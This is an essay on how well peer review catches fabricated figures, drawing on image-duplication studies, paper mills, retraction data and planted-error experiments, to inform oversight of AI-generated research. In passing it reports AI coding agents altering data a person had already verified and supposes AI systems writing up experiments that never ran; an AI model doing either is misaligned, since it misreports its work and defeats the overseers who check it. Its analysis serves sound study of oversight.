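# What peer review's failures with fabricated figures imply for overseeing AI-generated research

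## What does peer review check, and why compare it with oversight of AI research?

In peer review, experts assess a manuscript before a journal publishes it, usually from the text and figures alone. Journals use their advice to decide what to publish, and readers often treat publication as a mark of reliability, although reviewers have passed many papers whose figures depict experiments that nobody carried out. AI systems can produce research papers with text and figures that look right, in volumes too large for anyone to read closely, and the people who must check those papers are in much the same position as a journal's reviewers. There are decades of evidence on what reviewers catch in human work and far less on what anyone catches in AI work, so the evidence from peer review is a sensible place to start.

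### From submission to publication

Details vary between journals, but the main steps of peer review are similar. Staff check that the submission is complete, then an editor reads it and either rejects it or sends it out for review. At the Nature journals, according to *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*, support staff look into ethics and conflicts of interest at this stage, and papers sent for review typically go to two or three reviewers. Reviewers are researchers who know the subject, and journals seldom pay them. They write reports, the authors usually revise the paper, and the editor decides whether to accept it but need not follow the reviewers' advice. An editor can reject a paper even after accepting it if doubts arise about its integrity, according to *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors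 (ICMJE). After publication, readers can raise objections, and the journal can correct the paper or retract (formally withdraw) it.

Reviewers receive the manuscript, its figures and any supplementary files. The laboratory notebooks, original image files and failed runs normally stay with the authors. ICMJE holds that researchers should keep their primary data for at least ten years, so the records should exist, but journals differ widely in what they ask to see. Some want an independent statistician to analyse clinical trial data before they accept a paper. Others only want the authors to state whether outsiders can have the data. Even for "data notes", short papers written to describe a dataset, reviewers under Springer's *Peer reviewer guidance* judge the files only "to the degree that you have viewed the actual data files".

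In its *Peer Review Policy, Process and Guidance*, Springer asks reviewers what is outstanding about the work, whether it is original, whether the method is valid and the statistics appropriate, and whether the conclusions hold. It also asks them to comment on the quality of the data. The last item on the list is misconduct, which reviewers may report to the editor if they wish to make an allegation. Springer does not ask them whether the experiment took place. Some journals have narrowed the task further. Since its launch in 2006, *PLOS ONE* has told reviewers to ignore novelty and importance and judge only whether the research is sound. They still judge this from the authors' description of what they did.

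Springer describes peer review as a relationship of mutual trust between authors, reviewers and editors. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, also says that peer review depends largely on trust, and adds that reviewers too often take on the role without any guidance. The historian Melinda Baldwin writes in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Fraud and Peer Review* (2022) that a referee who assumes colleagues are honest will probably not search the data for signs of fabrication. A referee who does become suspicious faces an awkward choice between making an accusation and quietly recommending rejection, and junior scientists in particular may fear looking malicious. Her example is a political science paper by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, which passed review at *Science*. Its problems came to light only when a graduate student tried to repeat its survey methods.

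People disagree about whether reviewers should catch fraud, and the dispute is fairly recent. *The changing forms and expectations of peer review* (Horbach and Halffman, 2018) traces the idea that they should to the late 1980s, when American scientific leaders faced scandals and the threat of intervention by Congress, and cited peer review as proof that science could police itself. Librarians also took up the idea, and one speaker at a 1989 publishing conference argued that at current subscription prices, publishers should guarantee products free of fraud. Many editors never accepted this role. Gallagher's *Fraud* quotes Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*, who conceded that peer review "is not designed to pick up fabricated research" after a study in the journal on painkillers and oral cancer turned out to be fabricated. The public seems split as well. Discover Magazine's *Should Peer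 Review Catch Fraud* describes a *Nature Cell Biology* paper with identical images that supposedly came from different mice, and an informal Twitter poll in which just over half of 719 respondents thought reviewers should detect manipulated images.

Baldwin could not think of a single documented case in which reviewers uncovered fraud before publication. Several editors replied in the comments that they had seen it happen in private. Both can be right, because journals rarely announce that they have stopped a fraudulent paper, while one that gets published may become a scandal. Famous cases therefore understate how often reviewers catch fraud, by an unknown amount.

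### Fabrication, falsification and honest error

A federal rule administered by the Office of Research Integrity (2025) defines fabrication and falsification for biomedical and behavioural research funded by the US Public Health Service. Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. Honest error does not count as misconduct.

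A western blot, one of the most common figures in biology, illustrates the distinction. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a drug lowers the amount of a protein in cells. She extracts the proteins from treated and untreated cells, puts each sample in its own lane of a gel, and runs an electric current through the gel. Small proteins travel further than large ones, so the current separates them by size. She then transfers the proteins to a membrane and adds an antibody that sticks to the one she is studying. A label on the antibody produces a dark band wherever that protein lies, and a darker, thicker band means more protein. Readers usually see only a narrow strip of the resulting image, a row of grey smudges with captions above them.

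Suppose the strip has a dark band for the untreated cells and a faint one for the treated cells. If the researcher never treated any cells and took both bands from an old blot of another protein, she has fabricated the figure. If she ran the experiment, saw two equally dark bands and lightened one in an image editor, she has falsified it. If she did everything properly but put the wrong file into the figure, she has made an honest error, though the published strip is just as wrong and the reviewer may see the same strip in all three cases.

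Reusing an old blot for a different experiment is called image duplication, and a reader can notice it only by seeing both copies. If somebody draws or generates a band from scratch, there is no second copy to find.

Some image editing is legitimate. The *Journal of Cell Biology*, whose policy became a model for others, lets authors adjust brightness or contrast if they apply the change to every pixel and hide nothing. It forbids them to enhance, obscure, move, remove or introduce any specific feature. An older post on The Scholarly Kitchen explains the reasoning of Mike Rossner, who helped draw attention to image manipulation at that journal and later founded a company devoted to the problem. He argues that images are data, just as numbers are, and that authors should resist tidying them even when they mean no harm.

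Under the US rule, a false figure counts as misconduct only if the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The evidence must make this more likely than not. To separate fraud from honest error, the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) refers institutions to the research record, which includes raw data, notebooks, progress reports and the finished article. Investigators should check whether the problem recurs in other papers and, where there are many errors, whether most of them shift the data towards the hypothesis. Refusing to produce records that the researcher claims to have is also evidence of misconduct.

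So an investigator begins with the material that a reviewer never receives. No journal could do this for every submission, because the work is slow. The government estimates that complying with the rule takes an institution 80 hours for an inquiry (the preliminary stage) and another 160 for the report of a full investigation.

### Where AI research comes in

An AI scientist system is software built on language models that proposes, runs and writes up research with little or no human help. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a set of interviews with the company's researchers and engineers, presents such work, from forming hypotheses to designing experiments, as a possible next step after AI coding agents. The most urgent question it raises for policymakers and funders is how to validate the many ideas AI will generate.

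The US definition of fabrication applies fairly well to AI systems because it describes an act and leaves intent to the separate requirements for a finding of misconduct. If a system writes up a table of results from an experiment that never ran, the paper contains results that nobody obtained, whether or not software can intend to deceive. The requirement of intent, recklessness or knowledge applies poorly to AI systems, but it matters mainly for assigning blame. Someone deciding whether to rely on the table first needs to know whether the results are real.

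There are signs that the capacity to check research is already becoming scarce. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined usage data with a survey of 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that among those who save time by using AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The survey recruited through online panels and may over-represent heavy users of AI. Much of the shift also concerns laboratory work, which is a different burden from reading papers.

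In computational research, the burden falls more directly on whoever verifies the code and results. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) suggests that verification may be replacing code development as the bottleneck for finishing a project. It also warns that AI agents sometimes change data that a person has already verified, a problem with no close parallel in the blot example. A researcher can therefore check a dataset carefully and still publish a figure based on altered data.

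AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. An overseer might use a second AI system to look for faults, or audit some of the work, which here means checking it closely against the research record. Peer review is much older and wasn't designed for this purpose, but it amounts to a long trial of the simplest form of oversight, in which an expert reads the finished product and decides whether to believe it. If experts who see only the finished product miss plausible fabrications by people, they may also miss them in AI work. The comparison is imperfect, partly because an AI system can log every step it takes and a laboratory cannot.

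### How to measure a check

Answering that question takes some arithmetic, and it applies equally to a reviewer, a piece of screening software or an AI checker. The catch rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of truly faulty papers that a check flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound papers that it wrongly flags. An editor holding a flagged paper wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that the paper really is faulty. That is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

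PPV = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Here s is the catch rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and p is the share of papers under review that are faulty. The share of all papers that are faulty and flagged is s·p, and the share that are sound but flagged is f·(1 − p). Adding the two gives the share of all papers that are flagged, and the PPV is the fraction of flagged papers that are faulty.

The table shows how a check would perform on 10,000 papers if it caught 80% of faulty papers and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones. These rates are invented for illustration. In the middle row, the assumed share of faulty papers is 4%, close to the 3.8% of papers in which the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik and her colleagues found inappropriate image duplication.

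| Share faulty (p) | Faulty papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | PPV | Faulty papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 20 |
| 4% | 320 | 480 | 40% | 80 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% | 400 |

The check is equally good in every row. When faults are rare, most of the papers it flags are by honest authors, and someone has to spend time clearing them. When faults are common, its flags are trustworthy, but it misses twenty times as many faulty papers in the bottom row as in the top. We can't safely assume that p is similar for AI-generated and human-written papers, so a tool's PPV on journal submissions may be a poor guide to its PPV on the output of an AI scientist system.

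The ratio of s to f measures how well a check separates faulty papers from sound ones. If a reviewer flags both at the same rate, then s equals f, the formula reduces to PPV = p, and a flag carries no information. To estimate s, researchers need papers with known faults, and often they can get these only by planting the faults themselves.

A low catch rate also makes a pass weaker evidence that a paper is sound. In the bottom row, 20% of all the papers are faulty, but only 5% of the 8,000 that pass the check are. If the catch rate fell to 10% and nothing else changed, 19% of the papers that passed would be faulty.

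## How much fabricated work is published, and how much is later removed?

The 3.8% behind the middle row of that table is the share of published papers found to have one visible fault, image duplication. In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) searched 40 journals for research papers containing the term "Western blot" and examined the photographic images in 20,621 of them, dating from 1995 to 2014. They found duplication in 782, all of which editors and reviewers had let through. The number of faulty papers that had reached print was higher, because the researchers left out any that journals had already retracted.

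### Duplicated images

Bik did the first pass alone, comparing the images within each paper by eye on the publisher's website. She used no forensic software, but adjusted the colours in her Mac's image viewer when something looked wrong. Her two co-authors then judged each suspicious figure independently, and a paper counted only if all three agreed, which they did for about 90% of the papers she had flagged. False alarms should therefore be rare in the final count, but nobody knows how many duplications she missed.

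The researchers sorted the 782 papers by the most serious problem in each:

| Kind of duplication | What it looks like | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The same panel appears twice under different captions | 230 | 29% |
| Repositioned | Two images overlap, but one has been shifted, rotated or flipped | 356 | 46% |
| Altered | Someone has copied bands, lanes or cells within an image, or covered part of it with a patch | 196 | 25% |

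The most common simple duplication involved the loading control, a row of bands for a protein that cells make in steady amounts. Researchers include it to show that every lane received the same quantity of sample. Loading controls look much alike, so a researcher can easily paste in the wrong one by mistake, or skip running the control and reuse an old one on purpose.

The researchers thought that at least half of the problem papers had features suggesting deliberate manipulation. They considered repositioned and altered images, which make up 71% of the total, somewhat more likely to be misconduct than simple duplicates, because flipping an image or copying a band takes some effort. But they could not establish intent from the images, and journals did not always treat even the altered ones as fraud. One of the paper's examples of alteration is a blot whose last two lanes seem to contain an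 identical band, and the journal that published it issued a correction.

Several choices kept the count low. The researchers compared images only within each paper, so they would have missed a blot reused from an earlier article. They ignored bar charts, line graphs and tables, which can be fabricated by typing in numbers. They also did not count visible splices between lanes, or patches that seemed only to tidy up an empty background, though some journals would reject both. The rate can also vary greatly with the definition of duplication. An earlier study by Oksvold reported duplicated images in 24.2% of 120 papers from three cancer journals, but many of those duplicates showed the same experiment twice, which need not mislead anyone. When Bik and colleagues screened 427 papers from the same three journals under their own rules, the rate was 6.8%.

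The rate was below 2% until 2002, jumped to 3.6% in 2003 and stayed near or above 4% for most of the following decade. Image-editing software had become widespread, and authors had begun to prepare their own figures instead of working with professional photographers. Some of the rise may not be real, since older papers often have low-resolution figures in which a copied band could go unnoticed.

The rate varied widely between journals. It was 0.3% in the *Journal of Cell Biology*, 4.3% in *PLOS ONE*, which supplied about two fifths of the papers, and 12.4% in the *International Journal of Oncology*. Journals whose papers attract more citations tended to have fewer problems, but the link was weak. The *Journal of Cell Biology* inspects images in all its manuscripts before publication, and the researchers took its low rate as a sign that inspection works. They may well be right, but authors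 who know about the inspection may also take more care or send doubtful figures elsewhere.

Problems also clustered by author. For 559 of the problem papers, the researchers checked other work by the first and last authors, 2,425 papers in all. In 217 cases (39%), they found at least one more paper with duplicated images. Of all the additional papers, 11.1% had duplicated images, about three times the rate in the original sample. Having many co-authors made no detectable difference, which suggests that co-authors seldom check one another's figures. Because problems cluster by author, the best place for someone with limited time to look after finding one bad figure is the same author's other papers. An AI scientist system can write thousands of papers, and if its faults recur in the same way, one confirmed fault would be a reason to recheck many of them.

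### What one journal did about them

A journal that finds a duplicated image must still decide what to do about the paper. In *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, Bik, Fang and colleagues (2018), who included former and current journal editors, examined 960 papers published in *Molecular and Cellular Biology* from 2009 to 2016. They found inappropriate duplications in 59, or 6.1%. The journal corrected 42 of these papers, retracted five and took no action on 12.

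Based on their experience, the editors thought most duplications were mistakes made while preparing figures. That is hard to reconcile with the 2016 estimate that at least half of problem papers suggested deliberate manipulation. The two studies looked at different journals and used different evidence, since a screener sees only the published figure while an editor can ask the authors for an explanation. Still, a correction is weak evidence of an innocent mistake. An author who manipulated a figure has an incentive to call it a mix-up, and if a plausible replacement image exists, the journal may have no practical way to show otherwise.

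Each published case took an average of six hours of staff time to resolve. The journal then tried screening images after acceptance but before publication. In two months it found concerns that reviewers had missed in 12 of 83 manuscripts (14.5%). Screening and correcting them took about 30 minutes per problem paper. The 14.5% rate is more than twice the 6.1% found in published papers, but the sample is small, and an "image concern" before publication may cover milder problems than those in the published count.

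The same study estimated that as many as 35,000 papers in the literature may be candidates for retraction because of duplicated images. The researchers multiplied the size of the literature by the share of papers with duplicated images, and then by the share of those that deserve retraction, which they put at about 10%. (Five retractions out of 59 papers is 8.5%, and five out of the 47 on which the journal acted is 10.6%.) At a rate of 10%, 35,000 retractions would mean 350,000 papers with duplicated images. If those are 3.8% of the total, the literature in question contains about nine million papers.

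This estimate is uncertain. The 10% depends on five retractions at one journal, and sampling error around 5 out of 59 runs from about 3% to 19%, so the total could be anywhere between 10,000 and 65,000. The 3.8% comes from papers that mention western blots, so applying it to papers without photographic images would make the estimate too high. Counting only duplications within a single paper lowers it. Even the low end is more than twice the number of retracted publications listed in the PubMed database in May 2016, which was 4,160, for any reason, among more than 24 million articles.

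### Why a published rate is not a catch rate

The 3.8% rate doesn't measure how well peer review works, because it leaves out the faulty papers that reviewers stopped. Without knowing how many they stopped, we can't call peer review a failure because hundreds of bad papers got through, or a success because 96% of papers were clean.

As before, p is the share of manuscripts under review that are faulty, and s is the catch rate. Suppose that reviewers never flag a sound paper by mistake, and that journals accept undetected faulty papers exactly as often as honest ones. Call that acceptance rate a. Then the published faulty papers amount to a·p·(1 − s) of all submissions, and the published sound ones to a·(1 − p). The share of published papers that are faulty, q, is

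q = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p))

The acceptance rate cancels out. Solving for the catch rate gives

s = 1 − q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))

With q fixed at 3.8%, the answer depends entirely on p. Each row of the table starts with 10,000 submissions. For 3.8% of published papers to be faulty, there must be 3.95 undetected faulty papers for every 100 sound ones (3.8 / 96.2 = 0.0395).

| Share of submissions that are faulty | Faulty | Sound | Faulty but undetected | Caught | Catch rate |
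|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 380 | 9,620 | 380 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 500 | 9,500 | 375 | 125 | 25% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 356 | 644 | 64% |

So the same published literature could result whether reviewers stop none of the faulty papers or nearly two thirds of them. To choose between the rows, we would need to know how many submissions were faulty, and journals rarely publish anything about the manuscripts they reject.

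The catch rates also depend on the assumptions behind them. A fabricator can invent cleaner results than a real experiment would give, so journals may accept undetected fabrications more readily than honest papers. If they accepted them twice as often, the catch rate in the 5% row would be 62% instead of 25%. An incomplete count would mean the catch rates are lower. If Bik had spotted only half of the duplications in the papers she checked, the real published share would be 7.6%, and the catch rate in the 10% row would fall from 64% to 26%.

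The gap between journals could likewise reflect differences in screening or in the manuscripts they received. If the *Journal of Cell Biology* and the *International Journal of Oncology* had received equal shares of faulty manuscripts, and the *International Journal of Oncology* had caught none, the *Journal of Cell Biology* would have needed to catch about 98% to end up at 0.3%. It could have caught far fewer if it had received a much smaller share of faulty manuscripts.

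Authors can submit a rejected paper to another journal. If each journal has an independent 64% chance of catching a given fault, a paper with that fault will get past at least one of three journals about 74% of the time. Bik and colleagues had this in mind when they warned that unless journals make a concerted effort to screen, authors with problematic data will avoid the journals that do.

A company that lets an AI system write papers and later counts the bad ones it released would have the same gap in its knowledge. But it would have every draft, including the ones its checkers stopped, so it could estimate p by auditing a random sample of them. Journals could do something similar with submissions, or measure the catch rate directly by planting errors.

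### Fabrication as a business

The image studies treat a faulty paper as the work of its authors, but a growing share of fabricated research comes from paper mills, businesses that mass-produce low-quality or fabricated papers and sell authorship of them. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how fast paper mills are growing and how their papers get into journals.

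They merged experts' existing lists into a set of 32,786 suspected paper-mill articles. The experts had used both manual and automated searches, mostly for unexpected similarities between papers that should have been unrelated, such as shared text or images under different authors' names. A paper from a mill may look fine until someone compares it with others from the same mill, which a reviewer with one manuscript has no opportunity to do.

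Some papers do contain clues. Researchers have collected many "tortured phrases", odd synonyms that authors or their software substitute for standard terms so that plagiarism detectors won't recognise copied text. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) includes "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", apparently meaning smart grids and smart homes, from a group of nearly 100 conference papers that IOP Publishing retracted. (Retraction Watch is a news site about retractions and maintains the database that most research on them uses.) Readers need no specialist knowledge to see that "shrewd homes" is strange, so someone either didn't read these papers properly or didn't care.

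Richardson and colleagues estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature as a whole took 15 years to double. At those rates, suspected mill papers would increase sixteenfold in six years, and the total number of papers would grow by about a third. Retractions were doubling every 3.3 years, and papers with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers post criticisms of published work, were doubling every 3.6 years. If these rates continue, both forms of correction will fall further behind the number of suspected mill papers.

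The 1.5-year figure could overstate how fast fraud is growing, because the researchers could count only fraud that somebody had reported. The count rises when more people look or when a new tool makes one type of mill paper easy to find, even if the mills have not grown. The researchers acknowledge that large-scale fraud may always have existed and only recently come to light. They also say experts agree that most mill papers remain undetected, so the total is almost certainly too low.

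Shared images give a more direct view of how the mills work. The researchers took PubPeer complaints about images that appeared in more than one paper and built a network linking any two papers that shared an image. After they discarded the small clusters, 2,213 papers and 4,188 links remained, and the largest connected group had 622 papers. Tightly linked sets of papers tended to come from the same publishers at around the same time, as one would expect if a mill kept a bank of images, made papers in batches and placed each batch where it could reliably get papers accepted.

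If two papers use the same picture for different experiments, at least one is inaccurate, and honest mix-ups are not a believable explanation for reuse on this scale. Yet journals had retracted only 34.1% of the papers in the network, leaving about 1,450 unretracted.

### Reviewers who missed it and reviewers who were in on it

The batches raise the possibility that some editors knew what they were accepting. *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each paper, so Richardson and colleagues could test this. The journal had published 276,956 articles since 2006 and retracted 702. The researchers tested whether each of 18,329 editors had accepted more papers that were later retracted, or more that were criticized on PubPeer, than chance would explain, allowing for changes in retraction and criticism rates over time. They also looked for authors whose papers went to the flagged editors unusually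 often.

The analysis identified 45 *PLOS ONE* editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles and 30.2% of the ones it retracted. The journal retracted about 210 of the roughly 3,600 papers they handled, or 6%, compared with less than 0.2% of those handled by other editors. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted. One group, active between 2020 and 2023 and spread over four countries, sent most of their own submissions to each other. The journal later retracted over half of the papers this group had accepted, in nearly identical notices that cited concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review.

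Some of this concentration comes from the method, because the researchers chose many of the editors for their high retraction rates. Retractions also lead to more retractions, because a journal that suspects an editor will probably recheck everything that editor accepted. And a careless editor targeted by a paper mill might have much the same statistics as a corrupt one. The pattern of editors handling one another's papers is harder to explain as carelessness.

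Other journals have described manipulation more bluntly. In the summer of 2026, Elsevier's *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* retracted 120 papers from special issues, which are themed collections organised by a guest editor. The retraction notices refer to systematic and coordinated manipulation of peer review, according to Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues*. The *Journal of Medical Genetics* retracted seven of the eight papers in a 2019 special issue after finding that the guest editor had chosen the reviewers, most of them from a single university, according to Retraction Watch. At another Elsevier journal, *Science of the Total Environment*, most of the 165 retractions in 2026 up to September concerned suspicious authorship changes or editors' conflicts of interest, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal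 retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026).

Sometimes no real reviewer reads a paper. Authors can often suggest reviewers, and a dishonest author, or an agency acting for one, can suggest an invented person with an email address they control. The Scientist's *Mass Retraction* reported in 2015 that the publisher BioMed Central had retracted 43 papers after finding that a third party had supplied made-up details of potential reviewers for many manuscripts. Fake peer review is the most common reason for retraction recorded in the open database RetractBASE, at 16.6% of entries, according to its annual report, *2025 insights*. Manipulation of data and images accounts for 10.9%.

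These cases have little bearing on how well experts can spot fabricated figures. A reviewer who wants a paper to pass will approve it whatever its figures look like, and training or better software won't change that. Estimates of how often reviewers catch fabrication should not count papers accepted through collusion as reviewers' errors, though published totals of fraudulent papers include them. Oversight fails differently in these cases because whoever produces the work also influences who checks it. Mills have even taken over whole journals. Richardson and colleagues studied ARDA, a company that advertises guaranteed publication. Its list of available journals grew from 14 in 2018 to 86 in 2024. One journal on HIV/AIDS care published an article about roasting hazelnuts.

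When an index such as Scopus dropped one of these journals, its papers became useless to customers whose employers count only indexed work, so ARDA replaced it with others. Scopus later dropped a third of its journals that ARDA listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of its journals generally. So the indexes were identifying the right journals, but more slowly than the company replaced them. Scopus and Web of Science each remove only about a hundred journals a year, roughly a tenth of the number that publish mill papers.

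### What retraction counts measure

A journal retracts a fraudulent paper only after somebody notices the problem and reports it, and the journal investigates and decides to act. The yearly number of retractions depends on all of those steps. If twice as many people looked for fraud, retractions would rise even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

Recent retraction totals have mostly followed the clean-up campaigns of individual publishers. Journals issued more than 10,000 retractions in 2023, a record. In testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Retraction Watch attributed the spike around that year to Wiley, which retracted 11,000 papers after it bought the publisher Hindawi. For 2025, RetractBASE counts 6,844 retraction notices, 18.5% fewer than in 2024. Of those, 612 came from one Elsevier journal, *Heliyon*, which had issued 24 the year before, an increase too steep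 to reflect a matching rise in dishonesty among its authors. The fall in the overall total may not be real, since databases take time to fill, and both RetractBASE and Retraction Watch warn that their figures for 2025 are incomplete.

Raw retraction totals also grow because scientists publish more. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, corrected for this by measuring the share of each year's papers that journals eventually retracted. Among 107 million works published from 1992 to 2021, that share doubled about every 5.6 years, reaching 0.12% for papers from 2021. They stopped at 2021 because there has not been enough time to detect problems in more recent papers and retract them.

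Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, doubts that the share of papers retracted is rising mainly because research is getting worse. In Bradford's *Rising Retraction Rates*, he compares retractions to cancer screening, which makes a disease look more common because doctors find cases they would once have missed. More papers are now online, and more people have tools to compare them. The cancer researcher Jennifer Byrne welcomes the increase as a sign that journals are more willing to clean up the literature. But greater vigilance among readers cannot explain why the rate of duplicated images rose in 2003 in a set of papers that one person examined with one method.

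Differences between countries and publishers are just as hard to interpret. Venturini and colleagues found that retraction rates in China and India were about 4.5 times the world average, while the rate in the United States was about a fifth of that average. Baas (2025), in *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, attributes such variation to research practices, scrutiny and how easily journals retract, and cautions that a retraction does not always indicate misconduct. A publisher may have few retractions because its reviewers are excellent or because it ignores complaints.

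Retractions fall well short of the number of faulty papers. At *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, where somebody had checked every paper for duplicated images, five of 960 papers were retracted for them. That rate of 0.52% is over four times the general retraction rate of 0.12%, which covers every field and every reason. Comparing the general rate with the 3.8% figure for western blot papers would be unfair because of that breadth, and because most duplicated images may need only a correction. The essay *Retraction data are still useless* (2026) puts the unreliable share of the unretracted literature at anything from 40% to more than 80%, though most unreliable results involve no fabrication.

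### How long removal takes

For papers published in the last decade of their data, Venturini and colleagues found a median of about two years between publication and retraction. In NZ Doctor's *Killing the 'zombie papers'*, researchers summarise their analysis of 25,480 retracted articles published over a century, which found an average of 1,045 days, nearly three years. An average will be longer than a median here because a few papers take decades to be retracted. Both numbers cover only retracted papers, so they leave out the slowest cases, the fraudulent papers that nobody has yet removed.

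Part of the delay in retracting papers comes after readers have publicly pointed to a problem. Retraction Watch cites figures from PubPeer on 20,784 papers that attracted comments before their retraction, with a median of 10 months between the first comment and the retraction.

Removal has taken years at *Bioengineered*, a biotechnology journal owned by Taylor & Francis. The journal began investigating in 2021, after a surge in submissions and in requests to change the list of authors, a common sign that authorship is being sold. René Aquarius, a biomedical scientist at Radboud University, and his colleagues later examined about 900 of its papers from 2010 to 2023 and found signs of duplicated or manipulated images in a quarter of them, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. Web of Science dropped the journal in May 2025. That July, the publisher stopped taking new submissions and announced that it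 had marked more than 1,000 articles as under investigation. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the journal retracted another 119 in October 2026 and that the investigation is still going.

Other people use the papers in the meantime. Papers listing the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network as an author affiliation began to appear in 2019, and in 2022 Retraction Watch reported that the network was a scheme for selling authorship. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports that an August 2026 analysis of nearly 2,000 of these papers found frequent citations in patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents. A citation does not prove that a guideline depended on the paper, and some papers with a purchased author may contain real data. But the network had also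 acknowledged a nonexistent funder, and *Beyond Retractions* (2026), a case study of the network, concludes that retractions and institutional action have only partly dealt with its output.

Mark Hanson, an immunologist who studies scientific publishing, is less worried. He told Bradford that researchers move on from bad studies, that retractions don't achieve much, and that a prominent editorial note would be enough for fraudulent papers. Byrne, by contrast, says researchers waste time and money trying to build on experiments that never took place. Hanson may be right about specialists, who often know which results to distrust. People who write patents or clinical guidelines are less likely to know, and neither retractions nor editorial notes seem to reach everyone who needs them. A comparison of more than 170 flagged papers with similar unflagged ones suggests that authors keep citing a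 paper after a retraction or a warning notice. Just over 400 US patents cite retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*.

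## How many errors do reviewers notice, and what limits them?

The most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers notice is to insert known errors into a manuscript, send it to a journal's reviewers and count how many they report. In the best-known experiments of this kind, run at two medical journals around the turn of the century, the average reviewer noticed between a quarter and a third of the serious errors.

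### Planted errors

In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues invented a clinical trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine, filled the write-up with errors and sent it to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. Godlee's team hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, to see whether either change would improve the reviews.

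*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a larger trial at the *BMJ*. About 600 reviewers agreed to read three altered papers, several months apart, and two groups were trained after the first paper. Not everyone finished, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports which errors the reviewers found.

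| Experiment | Reviews returned | Errors planted | Average share found | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | 34% of major, 23% of minor | Nothing tested |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | About 25% | Hiding authors' names or requiring signatures made no difference |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major, 5 minor per paper | 29% to 33% of major | Training added about one major error, but the gain faded |

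Reviewers varied a great deal in how many errors they noticed. In Godlee's experiment, a few commented on four or five of the eight weaknesses, while many noticed none. Among Baxt's reviewers, the 117 who recommended rejection found an average of 39% of the major errors, compared with 17% for the 15 who recommended acceptance. About two thirds of his reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the paper's conclusions.

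Reviewers who notice few of a paper's errors can still reach the right verdict. A reviewer who has found three fatal flaws can reject a paper without looking for the other six, and Schroter and colleagues acknowledged that some of their reviewers may have done so. Even in the untrained group, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper. But these papers were unusually bad, and a fabricated paper may have only one fault. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing any given error, independently of the others. The chance of missing all nine errors in a paper is 0.7⁹, or 4%. If the paper has only one error, the reviewer has a 70% chance of missing it, and the chance that three reviewers working separately all miss it is 0.7³, or 34%.

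Even 34% is probably too low, because some errors are harder than others for every reviewer to notice. In all three *BMJ* papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation (an unfair way of assigning participants to groups) more often than any other error, and over 60% of those who rejected the papers mentioned it. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing half of the errors and no chance of noticing the other half. The average is still 30%, but three reviewers now all miss a randomly chosen error 53% of the time. A fabricated blot with no visible flaw belongs in the half that nobody notices, so adding ten more reviewers would not improve a journal's chances of catching it.

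Training helped a little. One group of *BMJ* reviewers attended a full-day workshop and another worked through exercises at home. On the next paper, reviewers in both groups averaged about three of the nine major errors, compared with 2.1 for untrained reviewers. About six months later, the gap had become too small to distinguish from chance. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 systematic review, pooled four trials of training, mentoring or feedback and found no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, though results varied considerably between trials.

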